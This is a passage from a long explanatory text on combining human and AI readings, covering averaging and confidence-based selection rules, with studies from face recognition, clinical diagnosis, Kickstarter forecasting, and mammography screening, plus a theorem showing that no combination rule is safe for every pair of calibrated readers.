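The 2015 algorithm was about as good as an untrained student. Under the normal model, its separation was 32% of the median examiner's, below the 41% required for an equal average to beat the examiner alone, even when their errors are independent. The 2016 algorithm reached 48%, and averaging with it did help. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, the minimum would have been 67% and averaging with the 2016 algorithm should have made the examiners' results worse, so the examiners and the algorithm probably shared few errors.

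### When the two were about equally good

The median examiner, when averaged with the second 2017 algorithm, had an area under the curve of 1.0, meaning that every same-person pair scored higher than every different-person pair. This is the maximum possible, compared with 0.93 for the examiner alone and 0.96 for the algorithm alone. The test allowed 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons between the two kinds of pair, so one wrong ordering changes the area by about 0.01, and the gain over the algorithm alone amounts to about four comparisons. The investigators had picked the pairs for their difficulty, so the result is weak evidence of how much averaging would add in routine casework.

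Averaging the judgments of four examiners, without the algorithm, also gave a median score of 1.0, as did averaging those of three "superrecognizers", people with exceptional natural skill at recognising faces. The algorithm offers a much faster second opinion than another examiner, since forensic comparisons typically take days or weeks.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a person paired with an AI labels distorted photographs better than two people or two AIs. They collected labels from 145 people for 4,800 images, made from 1,200 photographs at four levels of distortion, along with a confidence rating of low, medium or high for each label. Five image classifiers, each retrained to four different degrees, labelled the same images. The mixed pair beat both alternatives only in a fairly narrow range where the person and the AI were similarly accurate.

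The edges of that band follow from their formula and the correlations they used to predict it: 0.33 between a person and an AI, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two AIs. An AI needs at least 79% of a person's separation to be a better partner for that person than a second person would be. A person needs at least 72% of an AI's separation to be a better partner for that AI than a second AI would be. If people's errors were independent of AIs' errors, these figures would fall to 48% and 41%.

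For a hospital that already has a strong AI, the relevant comparison is between adding a human reading and adding a second AI, because running a second AI costs far less than paying a radiologist to read every image. Even if a human reading improves on the AI alone, a second AI may be a better investment.

The same experiment measured how much confidence scores add to the labels. The figures are averages over the five classifiers, on images not used to fit the model.

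| Information in the combination | Accuracy, least distorted images | Accuracy, most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and AI confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both confidences | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these and each side's typical errors by category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

On the most distorted images, human ratings add 5 percentage points if the AI gives only a label, but 1.5 points if it also gives its confidence. When the AI gives both, human ratings add only 0.2 points on the clearest images. This helps explain why the mammography formula worked with plain recall decisions. A screening programme that records only yes or no loses some information but can still gain a good deal as long as the AI's score is graded.

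Averaging graded human scores is harder because people use rating scales differently. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 37 superrecognizers with forensic examiners on a professional test. The superrecognizers decided quickly, with high confidence and a bias towards "same person", while the examiners decided slowly, gave more cautious ratings and showed no bias either way. In a plain average, a confident rater therefore has more influence than a cautious one of equal skill, unless someone calibrates the ratings first.

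### Diagnoses with thousands of possible answers

A medical diagnosis has tens of thousands of possible answers, compared with two for a mammogram and 16 for the distorted photographs, and this changes what happens when readers are wrong. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform, where physicians had entered 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, read the same descriptions and each named five diagnoses in order of probability.

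The formula gives a diagnosis 1 point for first place on a reader's list, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplies the points by the reader's weight, and adds the results across readers. Suppose a model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician lists the clot first and asthma second. With equal weights, the clot gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and asthma 0.5. Pneumonia would come first only if the model had more than twice the physician's weight.

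The investigators estimated the weights from a fifth of the cases, tested the formula on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

Adding one physician improved every model, although four of the five models were better than the average physician. Adding more physicians improved the results further. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases.

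For the best model, these rates imply that only the physician had the correct diagnosis in about 10% of cases and only the model in about 25%. A formula that chose one reader's list could easily lose more correct diagnoses than it gained. Adding up points works better because a list of five has room for both readers' suggestions. Wrong answers also tend to differ, so a diagnosis on both lists is probably right. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first, whereas two models did so more often. In a yes/no task, by contrast, two readers who are both wrong always give the same answer.

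Several features of the study could make the gain look larger than it would be in a clinic. The platform's editors select cases for their teaching value, which may leave out very common and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound. Physicians could stop after one diagnosis, while the models always gave five, which gives the models an advantage on measures that count any correct entry on the list.

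The age of the models matters more, because the gain from adding physicians was largest for the worst model and smallest for the best. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of the five tested. The experiment supports adding a physician to a model about as good as GPT-4, but it suggests the benefit would be smaller with today's models.

### When the AI was far ahead

Averaging did worse than the AI alone in a forecasting contest in autumn 2025. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and 19 language models which of 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most money. They all made their predictions while the campaigns were still running, so nobody could look up the outcome.

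The models compared every project with every other one, in both orders. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each, which produced one pooled ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, without AI and while on camera. The investigators measured how closely each ranking correlated with the money raised. For each pair of forecasters, they then standardised the scores to the same average and spread and combined them with equal weights.

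| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged with the best investor | 0.67 |

No pairing of a human with a model beat Gemini alone. For standardised scores, the average has a correlation of (0.74 + 0.45) / √(2(1 + r)) with the outcome, where r is the correlation between the two forecasters. This formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rankings. A result of 0.67 implies that r was about 0.58, which matches the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report for investors and leading models. With that r, the investor would have needed a correlation of about 0.57 with the outcome, rather than 0.45, for the average to match Gemini alone.

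Even with the best possible weights for these numbers, which give Gemini more than 20 times the investor's weight, the result is still 0.74. The model's ranking already reflected nearly everything the investor knew about the projects.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to averaging, because the investigators identified Gemini as the best of 19 models only after the results were in, whereas a firm has to choose its model in advance. The order of the models on a second set of 26 projects correlated only 0.54 with their order on the first, so the best model on one set may not be the best on the next. With 30 projects, a difference between 0.74 and 0.67 could also be chance. Part of the investors' disadvantage came from the study design. Everyone worked from summaries of about 500 words written by GPT-5, so the humans could not draw on information the models lacked, such as a product video or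 a founder's reputation.

The next table uses the normal model from the previous section to show the effect of a widening gap when nothing else changes. The radiologist's area under the curve stays at 0.86, the correlation between the two readers' errors stays at 0.4, and only the AI improves. The percentages are sensitivities at a specificity of 90%.

| AI's area under the curve | AI alone | Equal-weight average | Best-weighted average |
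|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 58.6% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| 0.92 | 76.4% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.96 | 88.8% | 86.6% | 89.9% |
| 0.98 | 95.7% | 92.0% | 95.9% |

Equal averaging starts to do harm once the AI's area under the curve passes about 0.94. A hospital that set equal weights when its AI was as good as its radiologists could lose part of the improvement from a better version if it kept the same formula. The best weights avoid this loss, but the human's contribution shrinks from 11 percentage points to 0.2. A radiologist would then still read every image but find only two more cases per 1,000 patients with the disease.

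Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much the same on questions about facts, long documents, expert knowledge and deception, though their rules chose either the human answer or the AI answer instead of averaging the two. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, a majority vote of three to five members of the public answered 49.9% correctly, and the best combination reached 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain from chance.

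By their counts, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a rule that always chose perfectly between the two answers could not exceed about 78%. The AI was right and people were wrong on roughly 28% of the questions, about three times as many. Experts might have done better than the public on the technical questions. On one of the deception tests, the public scored slightly higher than the AI, 83.3% against 81.7%.

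When people see the AI's answer first, a large AI advantage can also discourage them from correcting the AI's errors. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this the "dominance trap" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, which draws on seven clinical case studies. A fixed rule protects against this, but a better AI still leaves fewer errors for anyone to correct.

### The gap and the shared errors together

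Dividing the weaker reader's separation by the stronger one's puts the studies that measured each reader's accuracy on one scale. For the Kickstarter forecasts, the equivalent is the ratio of the two correlations with the outcome. The mammography ratios are rough because they combine a single point for the radiologists with a whole curve for the AI.

| Readers | Weaker reader | Ratio | Weights | Compared with the better reader |
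|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner and 2015 face algorithm | AI | 32% | Equal | No gain |
| Examiner and 2016 face algorithm | AI | 48% | Equal | Better |
| Investor and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human | 61% | Equal | Worse |
| Swedish consensus and eight AI programs | AI | 64% | Learned from other readers | No gain |
| American radiologist and eight AI programs | AI | 74% | Learned | Better |
| First Swedish radiologist and eight AI programs | AI | 78% | Learned from other readers | Better |
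| Examiner and second 2017 face algorithm | Human | 84% | Equal | Better |

Combining helped in all three pairs with a ratio above 70%. Below that, the ratio is a poor predictor of whether combining helps. The 2016 face algorithm was further behind its partner than the investor was, yet averaging helped in the face task and hurt in the forecasting task. This is probably because the partners' errors overlapped heavily in the forecasts but seem to have overlapped little in the face task. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on each reader's overall accuracy cannot, in general, be relied on to beat both readers.

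Learned weights don't always help either. The same mammography formula, with weights from American radiologists, halved the false alarms of single Swedish radiologists but did not improve on the consensus of two. A recall multiplied the odds of cancer by 9 for the American radiologists, about 23 for a single Swedish radiologist and 56 for the consensus, so the single Swedish radiologists were closer to the Americans. Weights can evidently still work after a moderate change of reader, but a hospital that changes its readers or its AI needs to estimate them again.

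The tests in which averaging clearly helped used AI from 2024 or earlier. The two tests with newer models involved investors who saw only an AI-written summary and members of the public who answered questions outside their expertise. Neither tested a specialist with information that the AI lacked, such as findings from a physical examination or a conversation with the patient. A much weaker reader has the best chance of improving on the AI's reading in that situation, because separate evidence keeps the correlation between their errors low.

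## Taking the more confident reading

Unlike averaging, which always uses both readings, confidence-based selection uses only one, and which one can change from case to case. The rule has two versions.

The first version compares the readings and follows the one further from the cutoff, as in the opening mammogram example. Both readers have to judge every case and give a probability, so this version saves no work. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) calls it the ideal way to divide decisions between a human and an AI, but adds that both tend to be miscalibrated.

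The second version uses only the AI's confidence. The hospital sets a threshold, follows the AI when its confidence is above it, and follows the human otherwise. Nobody has to read the cases the AI decides, and the human only needs to give a yes or no for the rest.

### When comparing confidence is the same as averaging

Let p be the human's probability and q the AI's, with a cutoff of 0.5 and confidence measured as distance from 0.5. For two readers and a yes/no question, the more confident reading then gives the same decision as an equal-weight average:

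1. The average (p + q) / 2 is above 0.5 exactly when (p − 0.5) + (q − 0.5) is above 0.
2. A sum of two numbers has the sign of whichever is further from zero, so the average lies on the same side of 0.5 as the more confident reading.

The only exception is a tie, where two opposite readings are equally confident and the average is exactly 0.5. The proof also works for log-odds, which are 0 at a probability of 0.5 and symmetrical around it. At a cutoff of 0.5, averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds and taking the more confident reading therefore give the same decision.

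The decisions can differ if any of the conditions changes:

| Change | Readings | Equal or weighted average | Most confident reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 20% | Physician 2%, AI 70% | 36%, positive | Physician, negative |
| 60% of the weight on the AI | Radiologist 10%, AI 80% | 52%, positive | Radiologist, negative |
| Three readers | 80%, 30% and 30% | 47%, negative | First reader, positive |
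| Three possible diagnoses | Human: A 5%, B 40%, C 55%. AI: A 50%, B 45%, C 5% | B | C |

In the last row, the average selects a diagnosis that was neither reader's first choice.

Measuring confidence from the new cutoff restores the match in the first row, but the result then depends on the scale. In probabilities, the AI is 50 points above the 20% cutoff and the physician is 18 points below it, so the result is positive. In log-odds, the physician is further from the cutoff (2.5 against 2.2), so the result is negative. A hospital that uses any cutoff other than 50% has to decide which scale defines "more confident".

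In screening, measuring confidence as distance from 50% would be a serious mistake. A radiologist who gives a 1% probability of cancer would count as more confident than an AI that gives 98%. The rule would dismiss almost every cancer that only the AI had found.

### Experiments with pairs of people

Much of the theory comes from psychology experiments without any AI. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays of striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast, and each person said which display contained it. Partners who disagreed talked until they agreed on an answer. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar abilities did better together than the better member of each pair did alone.

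In another experiment, partners learned each other's choices but not each other's confidence, and the gain disappeared. Partners who could talk still gained, even when they never learned the right answers. The benefit apparently came from sharing confidence and didn't depend on feedback about who was usually right.

In the model that fitted these results best, a person's confidence is the strength of the signal they perceive divided by the noise in their perception. Everyone's confidence then has the same random spread, and the pair's sensitivity follows the equal-weight formula for independent readers, (s₁ + s₂) / √2, where s₁ and s₂ are the partners' individual sensitivities. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) explain in *Does interaction matter?* that following the partner with the larger score implements this model. As proved above, following the larger score gives the same decision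 as adding the two scores.

The break-even point is therefore the same as before, with the weaker partner at 41% of the stronger partner's sensitivity. To test this, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one partner's display. When the weaker partner had less than 40% of the stronger partner's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone.

The weak partner harms the pair's performance because their confidence varies as widely as the strong partner's but is less informative. Calibration corrects this, as it does for averaging. If errors are independent, scores are normally distributed and both answers are equally common, a pair with separations of 2 and 0.5 reaches a combined separation of 2.06 with calibrated confidence, but 1.77 when both readers' scores have the same spread.

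Bang and colleagues tested the selection rule on the recorded judgments of 29 pairs. The rule beat the better partner only when the weaker partner had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity. That is higher than 41%, perhaps because the partners' errors overlapped or because their confidence ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. When partners differed in ability, pairs who settled disagreements themselves did better than the rule, and they tended to follow the partner whose confidence was the better guide to accuracy.

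### When confidence points the wrong way

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested this rule without any discussion between participants. In the first study, 38 people judged displays alone and rated their confidence. Koriat rescaled everyone's ratings to the same average and spread, paired the participants for the analysis, and took the more confident answer to each question. These answers were more accurate than the better member's in 18 of the 19 pairs. Taking the most confident answer from three people raised accuracy further, from 69.9% to 71.9%.

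Koriat then asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included many questions that most people get wrong.

| Questions | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast displays | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines and shapes that most people judge correctly | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes that most people misjudge | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

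On the misleading questions, taking the more confident answer did worse than either member alone, and taking the *less* confident one would have been best. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) calls this amplification, because selecting by confidence strengthens the majority's tendency whether it is right or wrong.

Koriat explains this by proposing that people answer such questions by sampling clues from memory or perception, and feel confident when the clues agree. Suppose 70% of the clues that come to mind about Australia's capital point to Sydney, and each person samples five and follows the majority. About 84% of people would answer Sydney, and 16% would correctly answer Canberra. When two people disagree, the one who answers Sydney has more consistent clues, and so is more confident, 55% of the time. The one who answers Canberra is more confident 8% of the time, and the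 rest are ties. Taking the more confident of two people's answers, and tossing a coin for ties, therefore lowers the chance of being right from 16% to 10%.

The medical equivalent would be a tumour that looks like harmless tissue to most readers. A reader who misses it is likely to be more confident than one who spots it. This can happen even when readers are well calibrated. A reader can be right on 90% of the cases they call with 90% confidence, while most of the errors come from one deceptive type of tumour. An AI reader helps with such tumours only if it relies on different features of the image than human readers do.

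Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) studied repeated judgments by the same person and concluded that, in an unfamiliar environment, averaging confidence is safer than always taking the highest. For two yes/no judgments, both methods give the same answer but different probabilities. If two readings put the probability of "yes" at 95% and 40%, selection gives 95% and averaging gives 67.5%, which is a smaller error if the true answer is "no".

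### Putting human and AI confidence on one scale

Suppose an AI is right in 75% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence, and a radiologist is right in 85% of the cases where they report 85%. If the hospital compares the raw numbers, it will choose the AI's reading, which is less reliable. The hospital therefore has to calibrate both confidence scales first, as it does for averaging.

Koriat's method of giving everyone's confidence ratings the same average and spread is a poor substitute because it removes real differences in ability along with differences in how people use the scale. Bang and colleagues found that it slightly improved the rule for pairs of similar ability and slightly worsened it for unequal pairs.

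Even perfectly calibrated confidence is useless for selection if it is the same for every case. If an AI always reports 80% and is right 80% of the time, its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) measure how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Recalibrating can't improve this figure, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

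Their theory also gives the best limit for the second version of the rule. It is the confidence at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the human. Below that point the human is the better choice, and above it the AI is. If a person is right 75% of the time regardless of the AI's confidence, their formula gives the following results for two hypothetical AIs:

| AI's accuracy alone | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | Cases the AI decides | Its accuracy on those cases | Combined accuracy |
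|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 55% | 90% | 83% |
| 80% | 60% | 82% | 82% | 81% |

The less accurate AI is the better partner because it is confident on a large group of cases and nearly always right on them. But the calculation assumes that the person is as accurate on the cases that are difficult for the AI as on the rest. If the person's accuracy on those difficult cases drops to about 67%, combining the person with the first AI is no better than using the second AI alone.

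### Language models and human experts

The regression of Yáñez and colleagues, introduced in the section on averaging, uses data to estimate how to convert between two confidence scales. With one human and one AI, it selects the answer of whichever has the larger weighted confidence, apart from the effect of a constant, so in this case it is a form of confidence-based selection.

Yáñez and colleagues tested 171 neuroscientists on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was real, and GPT-4 had changed the results in the other. The neuroscientists made 503 judgments about which was real and rated their confidence on a slider. They were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high.

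Three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, were given the same pairs. Each picked the abstract with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, and its confidence was the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts. The models were more accurate than the neuroscientists.

One human and three models can form 15 teams, counting single members. The investigators fitted the weights on 99 abstract pairs, tested them on the remaining one and repeated this for every pair. Adding a human improved every model-only team. The regression's advantage over the Bayesian method of Steyvers and colleagues held for the three teams of one human and one model. The Bayesian method would have needed 12 to 13 days for these teams.

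When the investigators replaced every confidence score with 1, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams of models. This is unsurprising for a team of two, because when two yes/no votes carry equal confidence, the formula gives the answer of the member with the larger weight.

Confidence mattered less for the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Adding a human to one or two image classifiers improved accuracy on the most distorted images, but human–AI teams did equally well without the confidence scores, and teams of only classifiers did better. Agreement between readers can evidently produce much of the gain when the confidence ratings are noisy.

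Yáñez and colleagues chose not to use the best available models, because an AI that is much better than a human leaves the human little to add. The gap between AI and human was wider in Xu and colleagues' study of GPT-5-mini and members of the public.

Xu and colleagues tried four selection rules. The first followed the AI if its confidence was above a limit and people otherwise. The second followed people only if their confidence was above one limit and the AI's was below another. The third took the more confident answer. The fourth followed people only if the AI's confidence was below its limit and lower than theirs. The researchers calibrated all the confidence scores and chose the limits on 40% of the questions, then tested the rules on the other 952.

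The second and fourth rules tied for the best result on the full test set. Their 0.4-point gain, mentioned earlier, amounts to about four questions. Across the experiment, 93% to 99% of the final answers came from the AI.

People were also much less accurate on the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. On 122 such test questions, the AI's accuracy dropped to 37.7% and the public's to 28.4%, so handing them all to people would have made the results worse. Picking the correct answer whenever either the AI or the public gave it would have reached 53.3% accuracy, so people got some questions right that the AI got wrong, but the confidence scores were a poor guide to which ones. On the deception tests, the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance.

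### Certainty bands in mammography

Mammography researchers have mainly studied the second version of the rule, with one limit at each end of the AI's scale. The AI's reading is final if its score is below the lower limit (negative) or above the upper limit (positive), and radiologists decide the cases in between.

The scheme thus applies believe-the-negative to low AI scores and believe-the-positive to high ones, which is the two-cutoff rule from the section on averaging. The radiologist's call cannot change the result outside the band, so the hospital can skip those readings.

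An AI probability can therefore count as "certain" without being close to 0% or 100%. In the earlier screening example, the upper cutoff was 8.3%, so an AI probability of 10% was enough to overrule a radiologist's negative reading.

The older "believe the extreme" rule has the same structure. It calls for a second test only when the first result is unclear. Here, the AI is the first test and the radiologist is the second. *Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) extends the idea to any number of tests. After each result, the doctor updates the probability of disease and stops testing once it falls below a lower limit or rises above an upper one.

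Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the scheme with recorded readings from German screening. They set the limits on one group of examinations and tested them on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two other sites. In the table, a lower limit of "97%" means that 97% of cancers in the first group scored above it, and an upper limit of "98%" means that 98% of normal examinations in that group scored below it.

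| Lower limit | Upper limit | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations dismissed by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone, one threshold | – | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 99% | 98% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| 97% | 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| 95% | 98% | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| 97% | 99% | 88.4% | 95.0% | 63.0% |
| 97% | 97% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 63.0% |
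| 97% | 95% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 63.0% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but several combinations of the two were better than the radiologist on both. The AI's area under the ROC curve was 0.95 on all examinations and 0.98 on those where it was certain. Part of that increase is automatic, because removing the middle scores leaves cases that are easier to rank. But Leibig and colleagues also found that the AI outperformed the radiologists on those examinations.

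The last four rows with a lower limit of 97% show how many false alarms result from believing the AI's positives more readily. If 0.6% of women have cancer, moving the upper limit from the 99% to the 98% setting adds roughly 80 false alarms per extra cancer found. Moving it from 97% to 95% adds roughly 180. These false alarms are one reader's calls before a consensus meeting, which would dismiss many of them.

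The study used a single radiologist as its comparison, although German programmes use two. Double reading had found all the cancers in the data, so two radiologists have a sensitivity of 100% by definition and the simulation could not show an improvement on them. The investigators also left out women without a normal follow-up examination, which may have removed some difficult cases. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the study and employed several of the investigators.

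Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, divided 114,421 Danish examinations into normal, moderate-risk and suspicious. In their simulation, the AI decided the normal and suspicious examinations and radiologists read the moderate-risk ones. Sensitivity was 69.7%, against 70.8% for radiologists alone, and specificity rose from 98.1% to 98.6%, according to Hospital Healthcare. The scheme removed 62.6% of the reading workload and a quarter of the false positives. Sensitivities this low imply that the investigators also counted cancers found after the screening, which makes the test more demanding than the German one.

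In both studies, an extreme score counts as a certain one. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands argue that a separate measure of certainty is better, because neural networks tend to give extreme probabilities even when they are wrong. In their study of 41,469 Dutch examinations, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), they used half of the data to set the limits and half to test them.

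Their AI gave each examination a suspicion score and an uncertainty score. The version they chose calculated uncertainty as the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If the uncertainty was low, the AI decided alone. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

| | Double reading | AI when certain, otherwise double reading |
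|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |

The AI decided 38% of examinations with almost no change in recalls or detected cancers. Its area under the curve was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so they would benefit least from the saved time.

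The AI could miss a cancer even when it was certain. In a 52-year-old woman, the first radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the second did, and after arbitration she was recalled and found to have a cancer that was not yet invasive. The AI gave her a suspicion score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain, so the scheme would not have recalled her. A 63-year-old woman with an invasive cancer had a suspicion score of 44 but an uncertainty of 0.98, so radiologists would have read her mammogram. Both radiologists had recalled her in the original screening.

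Automatic rule-out raises the share of women with cancer in the radiologists' worklist, but this need not happen if the AI decides the confident positives as well as the confident negatives. In the Dutch study, cancer was about as common in the uncertain group (8.6 per 1,000) as in the certain one (9.8 per 1,000). Radiologists would still see fewer obvious cases, both positive and negative.

All three studies replayed old readings, so none measured how radiologists would behave with the new worklist. The prospective Spanish study that Allegretto reported tested only the lower limit. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the Dutch savings would probably not carry over exactly to countries such as the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. A later study by Lauritzen's group, described in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists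 Mammography Workload*, found a saving of about a third. The investigators noted that results depend on the reading protocol and on how radiologists interact with the AI.

Under the Dutch scheme, the AI alone would make 19% of the recall decisions. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. That would add only about 4.5 examinations per 1,000 to their worklist, because almost all of the saved work comes from the low end of the scale.

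## Why no rule is safe without local data

Each of the score-based rules has failed in at least one experiment. Equal averaging did worse than the AI alone on the Kickstarter forecasts, and taking the more confident answer did worse than either person on Koriat's misleading questions. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that no formula is safe for every pair of readers, even when both are calibrated.

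### A theorem about calibrated readers

The theorem concerns two or more readers who each give a calibrated probability that a case is positive, and a deterministic rule that turns these probabilities into a yes or a no. The rule is "reliable" if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate reader in every possible population of cases. It is "non-collaborative" if it always follows the same reader, except possibly when another reader gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. (When the favoured reader gives exactly 50%, the rule must always choose the same answer.) The theorem is that every reliable rule is non-collaborative.

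So for OR, AND, averaging, confidence-based selection and any more elaborate formula that uses only the probabilities, there is some population in which the rule is less accurate than every reader. The construction in the proof gives a small example with 34 cases:

| Cases | One reader | The other reader | True status | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 20% | Positive | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 0% | Negative | 30% |
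| 24 | 20% | 0% | Negative | 10% |

In each row, Reader 1 gives the first probability in half of the cases and Reader 2 gives it in the other half. Each reader gives 60% to five cases, of which three are positive; 20% to 15 cases, of which three are positive; and 0% to 14 cases, all negative. Both are therefore calibrated. With a cutoff of 50%, each reader is right on 29 cases. The average never exceeds 40%, so averaging calls every case negative and is right on only 28. Taking the more confident reading gives the same result.

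When two readers disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, so their chances of being right must add up to 100%. In the first row, one reader is 60% sure of a positive and the other is 80% sure of a negative, which adds up to 140%. Each figure is correct on average over all the cases where the reader gives it, but at least one must be wrong for this group of cases, and calibration cannot show which.

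In the first population, the OR rule was right on 30 of 34 cases and beat both readers. A second population reverses the outcome. It has eight negative cases with readings of 60% and 20%, 12 positive cases with readings of 60% and 100%, and two positive cases with readings of 20% and 100%. As before, each reader gives the higher reading in half of each group. Both readers are still calibrated, and each is right on 17 of the 22 cases. Averaging is right on all 22, while the OR rule is right on 14.

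In the proof, Peng and colleagues take any rule that doesn't always follow one reader and build a population on which it performs badly. Such a rule must contradict Reader 1 for some pair of probabilities. They set the true answer for every case with that pair to the opposite of the rule's decision. They then restore calibration by adding cases on which one reader gives the same probability as before and the others are certain and right. In this population, the rule is less accurate than Reader 1 and no more accurate than any other reader. They repeat this for each reader and mix the populations in equal parts, and in the mixture the rule is less accurate than every reader.

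The theorem concerns the worst case and uses artificial populations, so it does not show how often a rule will fail in practice. It also leaves three safe ways to combine readers.

The first exception is to let a second reader overrule the main one only when completely certain. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the second reader may be right far less often on the cases where the main reader disagrees. The certainty bands tested in mammography treat the AI as certain at probabilities well short of 0% or 100%, so this exception does not guarantee that they are safe.

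Another option is to judge the combined probability instead of the yes/no decision, because the theorem covers only accuracy. The average's squared error is never higher than the worse reader's. In the 34-case example, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.106 to 0.081, even though it makes one more wrong call. All six positive cases have a higher average than any negative case, so a cutoff of 35% would classify every case correctly. But a hospital could find that cutoff only from past cases with known diagnoses.

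The most useful option is therefore to learn how the readers behave together. A hospital that had counted outcomes for each pair of readings would know that 60% with 20% means a positive case in the first population and a negative one in the second. Gains would also be possible if the human's and the AI's errors were independent, but nobody can guarantee that. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between human and AI errors and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the AI err in the opposite direction from the human had limited effect.

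### How fine the calibration has to be

Calibration always refers to some grouping of cases. An AI that gives every woman the programme's average risk is calibrated for the women as a whole, but one that is also calibrated within each age and density group gives more information about each woman. In June 2026, Nalisnick and colleagues analysed what happens to this finer calibration when a human and an AI work together.

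A proof shows that even the best possible combination of an AI's probabilities with a human's label generally loses the human's calibration but keeps the AI's. Suppose a radiologist can distinguish two kinds of lesion, one cancerous in 60% of cases and the other in 90%, but records both as positive. If the AI cannot tell them apart, the combined probability is the same for both, so it is too high for the first kind and too low for the second. In a simulation, the average calibration error within the groups of cases the human could distinguish was 9 percentage points when the two readers' information overlapped and 14 points when it was independent. The error was zero within the groups the AI could distinguish.

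Confidence-based selection sometimes has to choose a reader before the human has read the case. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a system that does this makes the fewest possible errors only if it can identify the cases on which the human is more likely to be right than the AI. That may be impossible if the human has information that the system lacks.

For example, suppose an AI is right on 80% of a group of X-rays. A physician who has examined the patients is right on 95% of the half where the examination was informative and 55% of the rest, or 75% overall. A system that chooses between the two readings using only the images always chooses the AI and is right 80% of the time. If it also had a record of which examinations were informative, it could choose the physician in those cases and be right 87.5% of the time. Averaging and other combinations avoid this problem because they include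 the physician's reading, which reflects the extra information from the examination.

Identifying where an expert has an advantage also becomes harder as the expert improves. A system that could identify exactly when an expert was right would require much of the expert's knowledge, and might make the expert unnecessary. This result is purely mathematical and assumes that both readers are calibrated, which is hard to verify even for fairly broad groups.

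### What each rule needs

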